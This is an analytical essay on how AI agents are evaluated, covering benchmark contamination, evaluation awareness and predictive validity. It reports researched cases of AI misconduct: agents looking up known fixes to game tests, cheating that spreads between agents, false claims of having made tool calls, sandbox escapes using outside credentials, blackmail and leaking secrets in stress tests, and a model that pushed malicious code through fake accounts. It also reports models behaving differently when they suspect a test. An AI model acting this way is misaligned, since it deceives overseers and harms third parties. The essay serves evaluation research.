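In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by removing tasks that a model had probably seen. They counted a task as seen if the model showed signs of having trained on the repository and the fix was already in the code at the model's training cutoff. Without these tasks, the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by 5% to 12%.

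Part of this drop is unrelated to memory, because the 174 remaining tasks include a larger share of hard ones. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but it would have fallen to about 76.3% even with the same success rate at each level of difficulty. Scores fell much more for older models, by 42.5% for the 2023 entry compared with 5.2% for the most recent one, from 2025.

Wu and colleagues also examined 30 tasks that the top ten entries consistently failed even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of them, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place. Interaction therefore gives some protection against memorization, because the agent still has to work out where the fix belongs.

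In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories without changing the tasks. Their software renames files, classes and functions, reorders the code, rewrites passages near the bug and rewords the issue. For example, it might rename Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`. The program works as before and still contains the bug.

On the full SWE-bench Verified set, three models lost between 6 and 11.2 points. GPT-5.4-mini fell the most, from 46.8% to 35.6%. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue alone made almost no difference. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

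This loss reflects more than memorised fixes. Knowing where things are in Django helps real programmers too, and a name like `LedgerSuite` could mislead anyone. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, which is reassuring, but that is only 19 solved tasks each time. If the score had dropped by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

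Recall is still a problem in some newer models. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build whole programs from a specification. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks out of 186 in which more than half of the 12-token sequences they wrote also appeared in the original project's code. Eight other models had none.

### Signs of practice on the same tasks

A model that has trained on a benchmark's tasks may learn what the hidden tests require. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check vocal ranges, which the instructions do not mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, list its instructions, and the list included all four vocal ranges.

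Textbooks give typical ranges for choir voices, so this could be an informed guess. Guessing is less likely to explain the wider pattern. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In the earlier audit that this experiment repeated, Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule. It relied on memory instead of what it could have observed, a failure that interaction should prevent.

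Small changes to familiar tasks can reveal a similar problem. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, so these drops don't prove that the models were trained on DeepSWE. But they suggest that writing original tasks, as DeepSWE's creators did, may protect a benchmark only for a while after its release.

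### Generated puzzles and Gemini 3's colour code

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use hidden puzzles for their official scores, so a model should not be able to recall the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can get around this by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be very different from something the model had already solved. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it.

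Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers that stand for colours. ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither the benchmark's name nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. If it had known the ten colours but matched them to numbers at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

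This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data contained ARC material. The model could have learned the code from public puzzles and discussions of them, which have been online for years, so this is only weak evidence that it was trained on generated puzzles. It also does not show that Gemini had seen any hidden puzzle, or how much its familiarity with the format raised its score.

Practice on generated tasks doesn't always undermine a test. A model trained on thousands of generated bugs may really be better at fixing bugs, and a programmer who uses it won't mind how it learned. But ARC Prize wants to measure how well a system handles new tasks, and with enough practice on similar ones, the tasks are no longer new.

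### ARC-AGI-3's private games

An agent can pass an interactive test from memory if the environment is fixed and known. ARC Prize's program for replaying recorded moves scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games without learning anything, and a saved patch will pass a fixed coding task every time.

ARC Prize's main defence is to keep most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are few and easier, and they leave out many of the rules that govern how objects behave in the private games. A developer who generates thousands of variations on the public games will therefore cover only part of what the private ones require.

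A developer could still invent training games with a much wider range of mechanics and happen to cover some of those in the private games. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting", but ARC Prize cannot see what commercial models were trained on.

### New tasks, private code and changing environments

Several benchmarks use newer tasks or private code to reduce the chance that models saw the material in training. The table shows how the same models scored on older or public tasks and on newer or private ones.

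| Model | Older or public tasks | Newer or private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% (SWE-bench Verified) | 19.25% (SWE-bench-Live) |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% (SWE-bench Pro, public code) | 14.9% (SWE-bench Pro, private code) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% (SWE-bench Pro, public code) | 17.8% (SWE-bench Pro, private code) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% (SWE-bench Pro, public code) | 51.5% (SWE-bench Pro, private code) |

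The first row comes from *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which ran Claude in the same harness with the same settings on both benchmarks. The 24-point drop is large, but memorization may explain only part of it, because engineers had removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-bench-Live's tasks had not been screened the same way.

A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids some of this difficulty. The best agent tested solved 22.96% of the new tasks from the original SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, even though the others were generally simpler. Familiarity with a project therefore seems to help even when the issue is new.

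*SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new tasks automatically. It compared models' results on tasks from January 2025 with their results on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks. Using one collection method for both periods makes the comparison fairer, although the tasks could still differ in difficulty. As later models train on newer code, these tasks will stop being new to them, so the benchmark needs a constant supply of fresh ones.

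SWE-bench Pro relies on legal and physical barriers to keep its tasks out of training data. Its public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but a licence cannot stop them. OpenAI's probe still found some recall, though it was rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete fix.

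The private part of the benchmark, which has 276 tasks from 18 codebases owned by start-ups, is better protected. GPT-5's 8-point drop and the 10-point drop for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026 are too large to be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.1's 5-point drop could be. The private code may also be harder, so even the larger drops cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. Outsiders also cannot check the private tasks for the kinds of faults they found in the public ones.

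Developers can also leave out tasks that a model seems to remember. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this when it reported Claude Opus 4.7's scores on three SWE-bench sets. This removes some of the advantage of having seen tasks before, but makes the scores harder to compare with those of developers who use the full sets. In *SWE Atlas*, experts rewrite the task descriptions. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that rewording is not enough by itself, since it hardly affected scores while the repository still looked familiar.

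Changing the environment for every attempt is a stronger defence against recall. A memorised route through a maze is useless if the walls have moved, and the disguised repositories apply the same idea to code. But if the software that generates the environments becomes public, developers can train on as many as they like. A test of whether an agent can handle something new has to change the rules as well as the names and layouts.

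### Answers found during the test

None of these defences stops an agent from looking up the answer online while it works. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, calls this solution contamination. It is separate from contamination of the training data and can happen even when a task is newer than the model. It was still uncommon in the records CAISI published in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks after reading a newer version of the code that contained the fix.

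Newer models do this far more often. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the original pull request or the corrected file on the web, and sometimes found a later version in the repository's history.

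The environment can also reveal that an answer exists. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, the installed copy of jq already contained the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had fixed it, and searched for the solution.

When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73%. Tasks it had solved with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score, so the 14-point loss suggests that Opus could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frontier model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

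The effect differs enough between models to distort comparisons. On SWE-bench Pro, the same restrictions lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point, but they lowered the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, by more than 20. Jain therefore does not consider Composer's unrestricted score reliable.

Agents that research questions on the web can also find leaked answers there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, an older set, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Across the six sets, leaked material raised scores by up to 4%. The effect on the total score was small partly because the agent could answer many of the questions without the leaked material.

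A coding test can block access to the web and the repository's history, as version 2 of SWE-bench Pro does. A test of web research needs the web, so its testers can instead block the sites that host the benchmark, keep the questions private and check the record of each search for leaked answers.

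## What an agent's actions show about its behaviour

A record of an agent's searches can reveal that it looked up a leaked answer. The rest of the trajectory shows how else the agent behaved, which matters to anyone who plans to trust it with passwords, customer records or money.

Suppose a manager asks three agents to put a report in a shared folder, and each agent's first attempt fails because it has no permission to write there. One agent asks the manager for access. Another finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it. The third changes the folder's settings so that anyone in the company can write to it. All three end by correctly stating, "The report is in the folder." Only the trajectories show how each agent responded to the obstacle, which permissions it used, and what side effects it caused.

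A trajectory also lets testers check what an agent claims about its work. Bousetouane put agents through 470 runs of 50 turns each in finance, healthcare and programming. Some agents said they had logged or updated something without calling the tool that does it, and some skipped required compliance checks. A program can detect both faults by comparing the agent's messages with its list of tool calls.

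Stored trajectories can reveal serious incidents long afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth.

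### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A success rate measures what an agent can do, but its conduct depends on what it tends to do when it has a choice. An agent that never leaves its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain its actions, may be well behaved or may not know how to get out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of both the model's ability and its usual behaviour. Anthropic tested how well the model could run a covert influence campaign in a simulation, using a variant with less safety training because refusals could have hidden the model's ability. It then gave the ordinary model harmful and legitimate tasks as an agent to see how it tends to behave. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate and ambiguous security work more often than the others,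 so it may be more willing to help in general.

### What models say and what they do

A model may not do as an agent what it judges to be right as an observer of the same scenario. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) calls this a judgment-action gap. Asking a model what it would do takes less work than building an environment and watching it act, but the answer may not match its behaviour.

*DelegationBench* (2026) measured how often models ask the user for permission. In one version of its 48 scenarios, the model judged a proposed action. In the other, it had to do the task itself with tools, and could ask the user a question at any time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its own attempts. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40% and 6.7%. The results show that a model's judgments are a poor guide to its actions, but they don't show why, because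 the two versions also differed in format and the second never mentioned permission.

*SEAM* (2026) compared what computer-using agents judged with what they did at the same point in a task. The researchers replayed one model's runs up to the page where the next click would confirm a booking. In one copy of each run the agent continued, and in the other they first asked it whether the action should go ahead. Across the study, models flagged most of the harms they went on to commit.

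Some of those warnings came from a tendency to object when asked. Without step-by-step reasoning, models advised stopping on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of matching harmless ones.

### The same harmful request in conversation and with tools

AgentHarm, introduced in 2024, was an early test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. It pairs each request with the tools an agent would need, and measures both how often agents refuse and how much of the harmful task they complete. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), its creators found models "surprisingly compliant". They also noticed that agents sometimes refused only after using several tools.

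*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentHarm's requests to compare how often models refuse in conversation and when acting as agents. The text of each request stayed the same, while the instructions and tools around it changed. The table shows how often eight open-weight models refused.

| Model | Conversation, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
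|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across all eight models when they had tools and were told to use them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B looked equally safe in conversation, but Gemma refused about eight times as often as Llama when both were told to act. Much of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible. A prompt that encouraged tool use without supplying tools made no consistent difference.

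Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by examining the models' internal activity in both settings, so the models do not seem to have overlooked the harm. With tools, however, a request had to register as more harmful before a model refused it.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A judge model identified refusals in conversation, while a program checked for tool calls in the other setting, and this difference may explain part of the gap. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could and tested no leading commercial models.

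Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including the commercial models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools containing sensitive records in fields such as medicine, finance and law. All six sometimes refused in words while using a tool in a forbidden way. One wrote that it "must follow data protection protocols" while requesting patient data and exporting a restricted document. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, the models combined a written refusal with forbidden tool use 219 times.

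The researchers scored the wording of the final message, so in some of these runs the model may have refused only after the tool had returned the data. A grader that read only that message would still have counted such a run as safe. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call also varied with the wording of the instructions, by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

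Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models harmless business goals and access to email and sensitive information about a fictional company. When the company's plans conflicted with those goals, some models from every developer tested resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets, although the same models had scored well on ordinary safety tests.

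### Why the rate depends on the scenarios

Lynch and colleagues designed their scenarios to put models under pressure, so the results cannot show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, have the same limitation. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

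Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model, Mythos 5.2, was less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

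The choice of scenarios can greatly change the measured rate of a behaviour. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 40% of scenarios where it can't finish the task any other way, and in 1% of the rest. Its overall rate is 20.5% if half the scenarios are of the first kind, but about 3% if only one in 20 is.

Comparing models on the same scenarios is more informative. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to suggest a real change in how the models behave in such situations, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little. Ruling out chance as the cause of that difference would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, if the two results are treated as separate samples.

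Unwanted actions can occur at very different rates in actual use than in sandbox tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That figure can't be compared directly with results from sandbox scenarios designed to tempt the model, because one task can involve many outputs and few of them offer any temptation to break a rule.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

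Some behaviour emerges only when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The design and main analyses of each experiment were fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway were cheating by satisfying the grader without doing the work.

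Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a line in the teams' instructions, absent from those for agents working alone, stating that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this line, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

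When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them in the record still cheated. The accepted label was therefore only part of the cause, since a cheat in the record also shows other agents a method that works.

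Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

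In a separate experiment, cheating did carry over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

These results do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

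A single-turn test can reproduce part of the effect. Two small open models, given the files in the prompt and limited to one reply each, also cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. But the tester had to know what to put in those files. A single reply also can't show cheating start in a team and spread from agent to agent over several rounds.

### Models that suspect a test

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

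A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure when models do act on it by examining their internal activity during automated behaviour tests. A judge model scored each transcript for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

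cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because the change could go in either direction. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 illustrates the second possibility. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

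Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for its actions, and may not be the real reason for them.

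Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox results could also be due to either.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly weakens the evidence from good behaviour. If a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and behaves well in all 960, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If it behaves well in those 40 too, its true rate of misconduct in such situations could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. This estimate also assumes that the 40 scenarios are typical, but the model may not have suspected a test in them because they offered little temptation to misbehave.

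Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Test results also remain largely reliable as evidence of ability, because suspecting a test does not enable a model to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, though a model could deliberately underperform. Vaid's comparisons are also fairly reliable, because all the agents worked in similarly artificial conditions. Suspicion could explain the differences only if it depended on what the record contained.

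Nor does the objection favour single-turn tests, since a lone question about a harmful act may look just as much like a test.

### More realistic environments

A more realistic environment is meant to give the model fewer reasons to suspect a test. A copy of a real project, with years of irrelevant messages and a task that someone needed done, looks less staged than an office with three files, one of which contains a password. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without the suspicious details. If the model behaves differently, the difference gives them an estimate of the effect that cheema found missing.

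This works only if testers can tell whether the model is suspicious. A model may not mention its suspicion, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes. AISI also warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Realism can also conflict with safety. AISI's test gave Mythos 5 real internet access, and the model targeted real people. AISI no longer provides such access by default. A sealed copy of the internet would protect outsiders, but the model could use any flaw in the copy to detect that it is in a test. Monitoring agents in ordinary use avoids that problem, but may detect harmful behaviour only after the harm has occurred.

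## Whether agent scores predict useful work better than single-turn scores

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PACE* that one SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while one HumanEval problem costs $0.004. A test that costs about 300 times as much per item should provide information that the cheaper one can't. Defenders of single-turn tests can argue that it rarely does, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and a cheap test therefore ranks them almost as well as an expensive one.

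### One ability behind many scores

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captured the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, an agent test.

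Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high (0.68) between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

If scores are this closely related, a few of them should be enough to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the combinations missing. Their method describes each model mainly by its overall level and two other numbers. When they hid known scores, the method recovered them with a median error of 4.6 points. Five benchmarks that don't require an agent (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predicted the others to within 3.93 points. That figure understates the error,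 because the researchers chose the five on the same data and counted the known scores as perfect predictions. In a stricter test, they predicted scores for 27 models using only earlier models and five of each new model's own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points.

Song and colleagues tried to predict models' scores on agent benchmarks from their results on non-agent ones. They started with almost 60,000 items from 19 non-agent benchmarks and the results of 14 models. For each agent benchmark, they held out each model in turn, picked the 100 items that best tracked the other 13 models' agent scores, and used those items to predict the held-out model's score.

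| Agent benchmark | Rank correlation | Average error (points) | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 0.89 | 2.23 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 0.89 | 5.12 | 90.1% |
| GAIA | 0.79 | 5.77 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.67 | 2.09 | 78.5% |

The predictions cost less than 1% as much as the agent tests, which is good evidence that a developer can compare models cheaply during training. But the method can't replace agent tests, because it needs other models' agent scores to choose the items and set their weights. Updating the predictor for new kinds of model would also require new scores from tests such as SWE-bench.

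Test items can also predict a skill without measuring it. Of the 100 items chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses only text, 65 tested visual understanding. Song and colleagues say this is because those items separated the leading models most sharply. A developer could therefore raise a model's predicted coding score by training it on visual puzzles, without making it any better at fixing bugs.

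### Differences among the best models

A high correlation across many models can hide differences in how two tests rank the few that a buyer would consider. Suppose two tests rank ten models identically, except that one reverses the top three. The rank correlation is still 0.95, but a different model comes first on each test.

Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which it says helps explain why benchmarks correlate highly even when current models differ on them. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks, but the same caution applies because the 39 models also span 2019 to 2025.

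Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions put 83.8% of pairs of models in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. Based on these figures and the number of pairs, an estimated 56% or so of the pairs less than five points apart were ordered correctly, which is little better than chance. The estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. Some of these closer pairs have such similar scores that a second run of the real benchmark might reverse their order.

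Single-turn tests also differ in how well their scores match agent scores. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models on single-turn tests of long documents and on agent tasks. The correlations were weak, especially for coding and tool use, even though an agent also has to keep track of a long history.

Gupta and colleagues found that subject can matter more than format. Their multiple-choice questions on spatial planning ranked models in almost the same order as an interactive test. The full set correlated less well with other single-turn tests: 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, which combines images and text, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, which tests chart reading. Qwen3.8 27B came first on GPQA Diamond and sixth on MMMU-Pro. Someone who can run only a single-turn test would therefore do better with one whose questions are close to the intended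 work than with a general exam.

### From a ranking to a success rate

Two tests can rank models in the same order and still give very different estimates of how much those models can do. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on an exam and complete 2%, 5% and 9% of a company's tasks, the rank correlation is 1. The exam identifies the best model, but the score of 80% greatly overstates the share of the company's tasks that model can complete.

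The prediction methods partly address this objection because they estimate scores as well as ranks. Using other models' results on SWE-bench Verified, Song and colleagues can predict a new model's score to within about two points on average. But this small error, together with a rank correlation of only 0.67, suggests that the models had similar scores. And the method predicts benchmark performance, which may differ from performance on real work.

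Predictions are less reliable for specialised work. Shi and colleagues hid half of the scores in their comparison of 54 benchmarks and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 6.3 points, but it was 20.2 for FinanceAgent, which involves researching company filings, and 22.1 for ResearchCodeBench, which involves implementing research papers. The errors were this large even though the predictions used other scores from agent harnesses, so a bank that wants to know how well an agent handles company filings has to test it on that task.

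An overall ranking is even less useful for predicting results on individual tasks. In Shi and colleagues' data, one factor explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32% of the variation in results on single tasks. Some of the remaining task-level variation comes from chance differences between runs. Even so, a manager who knows that one agent is generally better than another still has little idea which jobs the better one will fail.

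### Is there a separate agent skill?

If agents relied on a skill that single-turn tests missed, that skill might appear as a second factor in the scores. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found a possible example, a second component that was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agent benchmarks such as OSWorld (0.35) and negative weights to video understanding (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Claude models scored highest on this component, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title.

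Later analyses found different second factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found one that separates coding and long documents from web research and competition mathematics, so it groups web research, an agent task, with single-turn mathematics exams. Shi and colleagues found one that separates developers' own harnesses from the common harness Shi's team used for every model. Within the common-harness results, the first factor alone explained 73.7% of the variation. The evidence for one distinct agent skill is therefore weak.

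The correlation between single-turn and agent scores doesn't show that single-turn skill makes a good agent. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for it. One underlying ability may improve all the scores (a "deep" world), or the abilities may be separate but improve together because developers work on everything customers want (a "contingent" world). Scores would look much the same in both worlds until a developer neglected one ability. In a contingent world, single-turn scores would overpredict the agent score of a model trained heavily on exam questions and hardly at all on tool use.

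Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That seems reasonable, and it is also a practical reason to keep running some agent tests, because predictions from less expensive tests can't show when the usual relationship between the scores no longer holds.

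### Patches that maintainers would merge

Agent tests have to meet the same standard, because a SWE-bench score is also only a prediction of how useful an agent will be. METR (2026) examined this by having four project maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

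The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary.

METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks gets a corrected score of 50%. After this correction, scores from the automated tests were still 24.2 points higher on average than those from the maintainers (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

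The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not resolve the issue, or had bugs of its own.
- **Damage to other code:** it resolved the issue but broke something else.
- **Code quality:** it was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

A higher benchmark score did not always mean more patches that the maintainers would merge. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the score rose but the share of mergeable patches hardly changed, because many failures were now due to code quality instead of failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

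Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. So METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers only one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its 24-point gap may not hold for the models of late 2026.

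Some details of the study favoured the agents and others did not. The maintainers overlooked the absence of tests they would normally require. But they couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as unacceptable, although some of those tests are too strict. A small check found a valid patch among the failures for only 1 of 27 issues, and allowing for this changed the results little.

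The study shows that agent scores can greatly overstate usefulness, but it doesn't show that single-turn scores predict usefulness any better. Testing whether they do would require comparing both kinds of score with the maintainers' decisions, for more than five models.

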